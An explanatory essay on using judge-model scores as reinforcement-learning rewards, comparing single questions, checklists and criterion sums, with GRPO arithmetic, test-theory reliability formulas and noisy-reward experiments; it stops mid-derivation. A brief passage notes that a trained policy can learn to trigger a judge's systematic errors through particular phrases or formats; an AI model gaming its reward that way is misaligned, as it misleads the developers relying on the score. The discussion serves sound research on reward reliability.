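# One rubric question or a multi-item scale as an AI-feedback reward

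## How a judge model's answers become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods for training one language model on the judgments of another. The model being trained, the *policy*, writes responses to prompts. A second model, the *judge*, scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers mostly use a judge when a program can't check the answer. A program can compare a maths answer with the correct number or run tests on code, but it can't check medical advice in either way, and paying people to judge responses is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, puts the cost of one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more and one from a strong model at under a cent.

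There is less agreement on what to ask the judge. The reward can come from one question, in effect "how good is this answer?", or from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Psychologists who build tests and questionnaires have faced much the same choice for about a century, and their vocabulary is useful here. The mechanics of training come first because they determine which properties of a score matter.

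### From scores to updates

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on medical questions. In one, a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L, and the policy must work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies base deficit, body weight and 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because rapid full correction is risky.

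For each prompt the policy writes several responses, called *rollouts*. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. Suppose there are four:

- A works through the formula, explains why the first dose should be partial, and recommends 150 mEq.
- B reaches 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it.
- C recommends 150 mEq and warns against rapid full correction, with no arithmetic.
- D calls the acidosis severe, urges caution and names no dose.

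Suppose also that the judge rates them 9, 4, 8 and 3 out of 10. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, converts each rating into an *advantage*, the amount by which a rollout beats its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. The mean of the four ratings is 6 and their standard deviation is 2.55, so the advantages are +1.18, −0.78, +0.78 and −1.18. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes the tokens of A and C more probable and those of B and D less probable, with limits that keep each step small. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the second large model that older algorithms trained to predict a response's reward.

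If a judge rates every rollout two points too high, the advantages don't change, because the formula subtracts the mean. Only errors that differ between rollouts of the same prompt affect them. The formula also divides out the spread of the ratings, so ratings of 6.3, 5.8, 6.2 and 5.7 give the same four advantages as 9, 4, 8 and 3. A group that the judge rates almost equally therefore affects the policy as strongly as one with widely different ratings.

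*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this rescaling as a bias because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and keeps only reward minus group mean. The wide ratings then produce pushes of +3, −2, +2 and −3, and the narrow ones a tenth of that. Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length, which in the original makes the penalty per token smaller for long bad answers. In tests on maths problems with a simple right-or-wrong reward, the change substantially shortened incorrect responses. This matters when auditing a judge, because answers that grow longer during training may be due to the optimizer as well as to a judge that scores long answers higher.

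If all four ratings are equal, the deviations are all zero and the group provides no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through this case for groups in which every rollout is correct. The popular variants differ largely in how they treat the standard deviation within the group, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO filters out the groups where it is zero.

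### Three ways to score the bicarbonate answer

In a **direct rating** the judge sees the prompt and the response, with no criteria, and returns one overall score. The ratings above are of this kind. Gunjal and colleagues asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, got a finer score out of the same sort of question. They read off the probability $P(i)$ that the judge assigned to each number from 1 to 10 and took the weighted average,

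$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i),$$

so that a judge torn evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. Either way the standard of quality is whatever the judge brings along. A judge that knows the danger of 780 mEq will mark B down, and one that doesn't may well admire the arithmetic.

In a **whole-checklist rating**, the judge also returns one number from 1 to 10, but it sees the full rubric and scores the response by how well it satisfies the list. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. They write the reward as $r = f_\phi(x, \hat{y}, \{d_j\})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $\{d_j\}$ the set of criteria and $f_\phi$ the judge. The judge sees labels such as "essential" or "optional" and weighs the criteria itself, without a rule for combining them.

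In a **criterion sum**, or explicit aggregation, the judge gives a separate *verdict* on each criterion, met or not met, and arithmetic does the rest:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

There are $k$ criteria, $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The bicarbonate question has seven criteria. The published example lists weights from 5 down to −1, with the negative weight on a "pitfall" item about failing to mention the risks of overcorrection. For training, Gunjal and colleagues used fixed weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They phrased the pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the mistake earns credit. Plausible verdicts on the four rollouts would be these:

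| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe, needing caution | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
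| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the overcorrection pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.55 | −0.42 | +0.07 | −1.19 |

Response C has the right dose and the right warning, and the update clearly reinforces it under the direct rating. Under the criterion sum, its score is almost exactly the group's mean, so training leaves its probability about the same. Either outcome is defensible, since a doctor in a hurry might prefer C while an examiner would want to see the working, but the two rewards train the model differently on identical responses.

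B is the more awkward case because it misses the safe dose, an essential criterion, and still receives a third of the available reward. The instructions Gunjal and colleagues gave to the model that wrote their rubrics describe such a response as invalid, but a weighted sum does not treat it that way unless someone adds a rule to do so.

Gunjal and colleagues include the denominator in the formula to make rewards comparable across prompts with different rubrics. But it is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. It makes a real difference only in algorithms that skip this division, such as Dr. GRPO.

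*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a more general version in which each criterion can have a graded score instead of a yes or no. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic check against a known answer is the same formula with $k = 1$.

### What "one question" can mean

These designs differ in three ways that people often conflate: how many criteria the judge sees, how many scores it returns, and how many times the developer calls it. A whole-checklist rating uses seven criteria, one score and one call. A criterion sum with a separate call for each verdict uses seven of each, so scoring 16 rollouts on this prompt takes 112 calls, compared with 16 for either kind of overall rating. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a single prompt instructs the judge to assign every response a level on every rubric item, so there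 are many criteria and many scores but few calls. A developer can also ask the same direct question five times and average the five scores, which takes five calls and no written criteria.

| Design | Written criteria in view | Scores per response | Judge calls per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | none | 1 | 1 |
| Direct rating, averaged over five calls | none | 5 | 5 |
| Whole-checklist rating | all 7 | 1 | 1 |
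| Criterion sum, separate calls | 1 at a time | 7 | 7 |
| Joint grading, as in *From Constitutions to Control* | all | one per item | one call covers several responses |

The claim that "one question is enough" could mean that a judge needs no rubric, that it needs a rubric but only has to give one score, or that one call is enough. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, if a whole-checklist rating beats a direct rating, the criteria in the prompt explain the improvement, because both methods use the same number of scores and calls.

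Counting questions can also mislead because one question may cover two qualities. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked their judge to rate the "helpfulness and honesty" of a response with a single score. A questionnaire designer would call that double-barrelled, because a helpful lie and an honest non-answer could both score 5. Single-question designs can also give the judge different information. Gunjal and colleagues tested a rating in which the judge compares the response with a reference answer. This still produces one score from one call, but the reference answer gives the judge the correct dose, 150 mEq.

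*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses an older distinction from education between holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment; analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately; and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes or no. A direct rating is holistic, and the bicarbonate criterion sum is more or less atomic. The whole-checklist rating doesn't fit any of the three well, because the judge gives one holistic score using a list of atomic criteria.

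### From principles to prompt-specific rubrics

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model read two responses together with one principle and picked the less harmful response. Those picks trained a preference model, whose score was the reward. Anthropic's team had written 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison, so each label reflected one principle but the reward reflected all 16. The team's qualitative impression was that this made the preference model notably more robust than using the same principle throughout. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out a drawback, which is that a principle used alone to decide a comparison must be broad enough to cover most of what people want. Its own method trains a separate preference model for each principle, so the principles can be narrow. Lee and colleagues removed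 the preference model, partly because it becomes less reliable as the policy's responses drift from the ones it was trained on. They used a single 1–10 score from the judge model as the reward, and human raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. From late 2024 and 2025, more developers began training with rubrics written for each prompt, because they wanted something close to a checkable answer in domains without one. Shan and Shao describe this change in Bayesian terms, with a constitution as a prior over criteria, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, and a prompt's rubric as that prior conditioned on the prompt.

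### The same problem in test theory

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed over the twentieth century, starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the observed score. $T$ is the *true score*, the average a person would get over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test, and $E$ is the random error in this sitting. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T$. An *item* is a single question on a test. A *construct* is the quality the test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or arithmetic skill. A *scale* is a set of items meant to measure one construct together.

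When these terms are applied to AI feedback, the examinee is the response, not the policy, because the judge scores one rollout at a time and GRPO compares rollouts. The rubric is the test, each criterion is an item, and the judge is the rater. In the running example, the construct would be something like the clinical soundness of the advice. The closest human parallel is an essay exam with a marking scheme, rather than a multiple-choice test, because a rater has to judge the work to score each item. It is unclear whether the seven bicarbonate criteria form a scale in the strict sense, since showing one's working and choosing a safe dose may be two different qualities.

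$T$ is the average score this judge would give this response if asked over and over, which may not be the right score. If a judge reliably adds a point for bullet lists, that point is part of $T$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, describes RLAIF as replacing a person's probability of preferring one response with the judge's. The review treats how well the two match, and how the judge's bias affects training, as the key questions. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. If that is right, much of the error in a judge's score is part of $T$, and asking the same question again won't remove it.

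The random part of the error still matters because a GRPO reward ranks a handful of answers that one model gave to one prompt. These answers are often close in quality, whereas the pupils ranked by a school test may differ a great deal. An error of half a point that would be harmless between A and D can easily swap two rollouts that both recommend 150 mEq.

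## Random error and ties when the reward is one question

An error of half a point matters when the responses being compared differ by about half a point. Reliability is a single number that reflects how large the errors are relative to such differences. Psychologists usually estimate it from *internal consistency*. If people who agree with one item on a questionnaire also tend to agree with the others, the items must share something besides random error, and their correlations show how much. A single question has no other items to correlate with, so reviewers in psychology often presumed that its reliability was too low and treated a single-item measure as a fatal flaw in a paper. Its reliability can be checked in other ways.

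### Estimating the reliability of one question

The obvious check is to ask the same people the same question twice. If nothing real changes in between and the errors at the two sittings are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. But people remember what they said last time, and their feelings may have changed. Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, dealt with the second problem by adding a third sitting. Suppose the question has reliability $\rho$ each time, and the true scores correlate $s_{12}$ between the first two sittings and $s_{23}$ between the last two. The observed correlations are then $r_{12} = \rho s_{12}$ and $r_{23} = \rho s_{23}$. If the change in one interval doesn't depend on the change in the other, $r_{13} = \rho s_{12} s_{23}$, and the real change cancels:

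$$\frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}} = \rho$$

Mund and colleagues put three loneliness questions to 411 people, two weeks apart, and about two-thirds came back each time. The reliability estimates were 0.71 for "I feel lonely", 0.82 for "I feel alone" and 0.77 for a question about how often the person felt lonely. They also cite 0.75 for a single self-esteem question. Earlier estimates for loneliness were lower, between 0.46 and 0.60, and came from models that separate lasting differences between people from momentary ones. Such models usually count real but passing changes as error, which lowers the estimate, according to *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012). Mund and colleagues report that models that avoid this gave an average of 0.72 for one life-satisfaction question across four studies. Longer scales still have an advantage. In *Changes in life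 satisfaction over six years in the general population*, every item of a five-item scale was less stable over the period than the total, which correlated 0.66 with itself.

The other common method needs one sitting and a longer scale for the same construct. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{xy} = \rho_{xy}\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between the single question $x$ and the scale $y$, $\rho_{xy}$ is the correlation between their true scores, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. Internal consistency supplies $r_{yy}$. If the question and the scale measure exactly the same thing, $\rho_{xy}$ is 1, and the only unknown left is

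$$r_{xx} = \frac{r_{xy}^2}{r_{yy}}$$

This is the *correction for attenuation* in reverse. Wanous, Reichers and Hudy applied it to job satisfaction in 1997, pooling 28 correlations from 17 studies with 7,682 people. One question about overall satisfaction correlated 0.63 on average with a full scale, or 0.67 after correction for the scale's error. Squaring 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.45 for the single question. That is a minimum, because any difference between what the question and the scale measure lowers the result. If the true scores correlate 0.9, the reliability is 0.55. Their estimates ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the assumptions. An earlier demonstration of the method, *Estimating the Reliability of a Single-Item Measure*, gave an average minimum of 0.57 across three constructs.

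The figure depends heavily on the question. Among 562 faculty members at two Canadian community colleges, the method gave 0.80 for satisfaction with supervision, 0.45 for overall job satisfaction and only 0.21 for job dissatisfaction. Loo (2002), in *A caveat on using single‐item versus multiple‐item scales*, applied the method to "belief in a just world" and found qualified support for single items, but only for homogeneous constructs. A low estimate is hard to interpret because the question may be noisy or may measure something narrower than the scale does.

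Steinberg, Yanagida and colleagues (2024), in *Undergraduates' workplace learning in health sciences education*, took 29 single items from longer scales and tested them on 214 veterinary students. They estimated each item's reliability as the share of its variance that the scale's common factor explains. Twenty items had reliabilities above 0.70, seven between 0.65 and 0.70, and two below 0.65. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the items partly for their strong correlations with the common factor in the same data, and some of those correlations will have been strong partly by chance.

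Zhang and Colvin (2024), in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment*, tested five ways of estimating a single item's reliability on simulated answers, where the true reliability is known. They created 36 conditions with 1,000 datasets each by varying the sample size, the length and quality of the comparison scale, and its correlation with the single item. All five methods gave estimates that were too low in most conditions. The attenuation method's typical error ranged from 0.16 too low to 0.03 too high across conditions. The method that did best in 31 conditions estimates how often people would reach the same answer level twice from how often they reach neighbouring levels on similar items. Zhang and Colvin recommend reporting both methods' estimates as a range. For people, then, a reliability of 0.5 is a cautious guess for one broad question, and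 0.7 or more is common for a narrow one.

Most of these workarounds are unnecessary with a judge model, because each call is independent of the last and the response being scored doesn't change. A developer can score a set of responses twice and correlate the two sets of scores. But a judge set to always choose its most probable token will give nearly the same scores both times, so the correlation will be close to 1 even if the question is poor.

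Reliability also depends on how much the true scores of the rated responses differ. Suppose a judge's ratings of the same response fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a bank of good and bad answers to many prompts, true scores might have a standard deviation of 2 points, which gives a reliability of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Among rollouts of one prompt, true scores might have a standard deviation of half a point, which gives a reliability of $0.25/(0.25+1) = 0.2$. Only the second figure matters for GRPO, so the retest should compare rollouts within prompts.

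### Several questions, or one question several times

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula in 1910 for how reliability grows with the length of a test. Take $k$ *parallel* items, meaning items that measure the same true score with equal error variance and independent errors. Write $\sigma_T^2$ for the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ for the error variance of one item. When the items are added up, the true part of the score becomes $k$ times larger, so its variance becomes $k^2\sigma_T^2$. The errors partly cancel, and their variance grows only to $k\sigma_E^2$. The reliability of the total is

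$$\rho_k = \frac{k^2\sigma_T^2}{k^2\sigma_T^2 + k\sigma_E^2} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1 = \sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2)$ is the reliability of one item. An item with reliability 0.5 gives

$$\rho_4 = \frac{4 \times 0.5}{1 + 3 \times 0.5} = 0.80, \qquad \rho_8 = \frac{8 \times 0.5}{1 + 7 \times 0.5} = 0.89.$$

Each added item raises reliability by less than the one before. Two items give a reliability of 0.67, sixteen give 0.94, and it takes nineteen to reach 0.95. Starting from the within-prompt reliability of 0.2 above, four items give only 0.5, and it takes sixteen to reach 0.8.

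Real items are rarely parallel, and adding poor ones can make a scale less reliable. In the data from Steinberg and colleagues, one question about asking for advice when something was unclear had an estimated reliability of 0.84, while the five-item scale that contained it had a reliability of 0.71.

When a judge answers the same question eight times, the formula applies only to the part of the error that changes from call to call. A judge may also interpret a particular wording in its own way. If it takes "complete" to include shown arithmetic, it will mark down response C in the bicarbonate example on every call. Under the definition in the previous section, this effect is part of the true score, because averaging over repeats doesn't remove it. Once there are several questions about the same quality, it makes more sense to reserve "true score" for what the questions have in common and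 to count the effect of each question's wording as error.

Let $\sigma_W^2$ be the error variance due to wording and $\sigma_F^2$ the variance due to the judge's fluctuation between calls. Eight calls with one question leave an error variance of $\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_F^2/8$. Eight parallel questions with one call each leave $(\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_F^2)/8$. Both rows of this table start from a single answer with reliability 0.5:

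| Source of the error | One question, eight calls | One question, unlimited calls | Eight parallel questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% fluctuation, 20% wording | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 20% fluctuation, 80% wording | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

If the judge's scores barely vary between calls, repeated calls are nearly a waste of money. The last column is also optimistic for a judge model because it assumes independent wording errors, but one judge may make the same mistake on all eight questions.

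### What random error does to an update

Suppose the judge's score is $R + \varepsilon$, where $R$ is the score it ought to give and $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages zero for every response. In its simplest form, policy-gradient training moves the policy along the average of reward times $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$, the direction that makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ more probable. With the noisy score this average is

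$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R+\varepsilon)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,|\,x,y]\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

and the last term is zero. The noise changes the individual updates but not the direction they take on average. Training needs more rollouts to cover the same ground. Subtracting the group mean doesn't alter this.

A yes/no verdict can't have an error that averages zero in this sense, since a good response can only lose from a mistake and a bad one can only gain. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give the corresponding result. Let the judge wrongly accept a share $\rho^+$ of bad responses and wrongly reject a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict and $\tilde r$ the one the judge gives,

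$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*.$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers ($\rho^+ = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of good ones ($\rho^- = 0.1$) has $J = 0.7$, so the average signal is 70% as strong. At $J = 0$ the verdicts carry no information, and when $J$ is negative they train the policy in the wrong direction.

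These results are exact only for the simplest updates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which the noise inflates. In a large group with additive noise, this multiplies the expected advantage by roughly the square root of the reliability, leaving 71% of its clean value at reliability 0.5 and 45% at 0.2. Because the division rescales even small score differences to unit standard deviation, random variation in the judge's scores can determine the update when rollouts are nearly equal in quality. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the same contrast between updates with and without the division for verdicts that flip at random. The gradient of Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, scales by exactly $J$, while GRPO needs a further correction for the distorted standard deviation.

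GRPO limits step size by clipping, which removes some contributions to the update depending on the sign of the advantage. As a result, wrong contributions no longer cancel evenly against right ones.

Slower learning can also become a permanent loss in performance. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. If noise weakens the reward signal and the penalty stays the same, the two balance sooner, and training settles at a lower level of performance. Gupta and Joshi note that more steps may not close that gap. All of this assumes that, among responses of equal quality, errors don't depend on content. If a certain phrase or format triggers an error, the policy can learn to trigger it, and averaging over rollouts won't remove it.

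### Experiments with deliberately noisy rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed, much like a rubric with three equally weighted criteria. They then flipped test results at random in the training reward and evaluated the policy with the correct tests. With a flip rate of 10%, the best validation scores were:

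| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for all rollouts of a prompt | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all rollouts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most about 1.5 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for errors that hit rollouts individually. Plesner and colleagues also tried higher rates of group-wide flips on Qwen3 8B. Average scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of nearly 3 points.

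The losses are mild when noise flips every result in a group together. Such a flip exactly reverses every advantage, so with flip rate $p$ the expected advantage is $(1-2p)A$, or 80% of the clean value at $p = 0.1$. Individual flips shrink the expected reward by the same factor but do more damage, because they distort the comparison between rollouts in the group. The paper's encouraging title is based mainly on whole-group flips, but a judge that scores rollouts in separate calls produces individual ones.

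Spearman–Brown suggests that separate errors on three tests should do less harm than errors that hit all three at once, because they partly cancel. The results in the table are inconclusive, since GLM4 9B did a little better with separate errors and Qwen3 8B a little worse, with only one or two runs each. Separate errors also disturb more groups, which may complicate the comparison. If eight rollouts all pass all three tests, a 10% flip rate per rollout leaves the group undisturbed 43% of the time. With separate errors on each test, there are 24 chances of a flip, and that figure falls to 8%. The disturbed groups then push the policy towards some correct programs and away from others for no reason.

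*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also trained on code, flipping verdicts independently for each rollout. It used eight rollouts per prompt, five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi report its results. With a very poor judge ($J = 0.3$), the success rate on new problems was 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8% with perfect verdicts. The policy learned nothing at $J = 0$ and collapsed when $J$ was negative. These results fit the theory fairly well, except that the theory doesn't explain why wrong acceptances lowered the success rate more than wrong rejections at the same $J$.

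In other experiments, random error sometimes did much more harm. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, that setup had a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and a short test with clipping restored recovered about 6 points. Correcting the reward for known error rates raised maths scores by up to 6.7 points. In another experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, against 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, which a simple multiplier doesn't predict.

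*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the idea of robustness. It argues that earlier training sets described as noisy contained many correct labels, which made the policies look more tolerant than they were. Its experiments used reference answers drawn from the model's mistakes and verified to be wrong. The average loss over five maths benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the milder findings by the kind of error, since a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, whereas a random flip rewards it only occasionally. I find this partly persuasive, but it doesn't explain the large losses under random flips.

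If a policy improves even on random rewards, its improvement on noisy ones is weak evidence that the noise did no harm. Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one suspected cause is that the Qwen model had been exposed to the benchmark before this training. Of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

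These experiments mostly concern verdicts on code, maths and science questions with known answers. They support using a judge with moderate random error, provided the developer checks more than one model family. They provide little evidence about a 1–10 rating of medical advice, where the judge's errors are less likely to be random. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in single runs.

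### Ties when the answer is yes or no

Random error gives rollouts different scores when their quality is the same. A coarse question gives them the same score when their quality differs. Suppose the reward is one question, "Is this advice clinically sound?", and the judge answers yes or no. If a rollout for a given prompt passes with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts receive the same verdict with probability

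$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

and the group then teaches the policy nothing. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.9$ this is $0.9^8 + 0.1^8$, or about 0.43.

| Pass rate for the prompt | Tied groups, 8 rollouts | Tied groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The table is symmetrical, so a question that 10% of rollouts pass ties as often as one that 90% pass. A yes/no question therefore works best in the middle of training and provides less signal as the policy passes more often. Estimating ties from the average pass rate gives too low a figure, because pass rates differ between prompts. If the policy always passes on half the prompts and passes 80% of the time on the rest, the overall rate is 0.9, but 58% of groups of eight are ties.

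Some groups avoid a tie only because the judge makes an error. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers, it will reject at least one rollout in 34% of groups whose eight rollouts are all sound. When it rejects exactly one, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. As the policy improves, a growing share of the remaining signal can come from such errors. A falling share of tied groups is therefore not proof that a judge question has become more informative.

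### Getting a finer score out of one question

**A wider scale** is the easiest remedy. Suppose a judge on a 1–10 scale gives 60% of rollouts an 8, 30% a 7 and 10% a 9. Only about 2% of groups of eight are then complete ties, but 46% of pairs within a group still have equal scores, and much of the difference between a 7 and an 8 may be random error. Adding points to a scale doesn't necessarily add information. Zhang and Colvin cite research in which seven-point and ten-point scales did not outperform five-point ones in questionnaires for people. A scale used in GRPO has a different purpose, which is to separate a few similar responses, so the questionnaire result is a reason for caution more than a prediction.

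**Averaging several verdicts** turns yes and no into a fraction. If the judge would pass one rollout on 95% of calls and another on 75%, the average can in principle separate them, although both usually pass. Five calls per rollout aren't enough to do this reliably, because the expected difference is 0.20 and its standard error is 0.22. With twenty calls, the standard error falls to 0.11. Averaging doesn't help if the judge gives the same verdict every time, because the mean is still 0 or 1.

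**The judge's probability of "yes"** offers the same kind of fraction without repeated calls. The developer reads the probabilities the judge assigns to the words "Yes" and "No" as its next token and computes

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

Lee and colleagues did the equivalent for a 1–10 rating by averaging the ten numbers, weighted by their probabilities. This method requires access to token probabilities. It also works less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first, since the reasoning may nearly determine the answer. A developer would then have to average over several separately sampled chains of reasoning, which brings back the extra computation.

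Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to get a judgment on one criterion from the same judge. They used its written yes/no verdict, its probability of "yes", or a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the verdict from the judge's internal activations. They measured agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science rubrics using macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the "met" and "not met" classes and has a maximum of 1.

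| Judge | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The probability of "yes" did clearly better than the written verdict for the two larger judges, but barely better for the smallest. These figures were calculated after rounding each probability to yes or no, so they don't show whether the finer differences between probabilities are real. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4o's labels.

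Xie and colleagues then used some of these judges as GRPO rewards, adding up the scores over each question's rubric. GPT-4o again graded the trained policies. The starting policy scored 0.232. Among the 8B judges, training with written verdicts raised the score to 0.594, while training with the probe's graded scores raised it to 0.506. Training with the 1.7B probe raised it to 0.643, higher than either. The researchers did not train a policy on the probability of "yes".

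In their diagnostics, the larger probes gave more of the policy's rollouts scores close to the extremes, which left less variation within each group and may explain the poor result. A continuous probability can be nearly binary in practice. For example, eight rollouts that score between 0.991 and 0.997 aren't tied, but the differences between their scores may be meaningless.

| Readout of one question | Judge calls per response | Possible scores | Where it fails |
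|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no verdict | 1 | 2 | Most rollouts pass, or most fail |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 1 | 10 | Ratings cluster on two or three numbers |
| Average of five verdicts | 5 | 6 | The judge repeats itself, or five calls are too few |
| Probability of "yes" | 1 | Continuous | Scores bunch near 0 or 1 |
| Probe | 1 | Continuous | The same bunching, and it needs labelled examples |

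If the judge's token probabilities are available, I would first try using the probability of "yes" as the reward, because it needs no extra judge calls. To test it, I would reword the question slightly, score the same rollouts again, and check whether rollouts with slightly different scores on the same prompt keep their order. Repeating the identical call is a poor test because the probabilities will barely change.

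## Judge errors that extra questions do not cancel

The Spearman-Brown formula gives eight parallel questions a combined reliability of 0.89 if each has a reliability of 0.5, but it assumes that their errors are independent. When one judge answers all eight, it may well misjudge a response on one question and then misjudge it on the next. The more strongly these errors correlate, the less the extra questions improve reliability.

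Suppose a judge answers $K$ questions about a response. Each answer has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors on any two questions correlate at $r$. The variance of their sum contains $K$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Taking the mean divides the sum by $K$ and its variance by $K^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\,r\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right]$$

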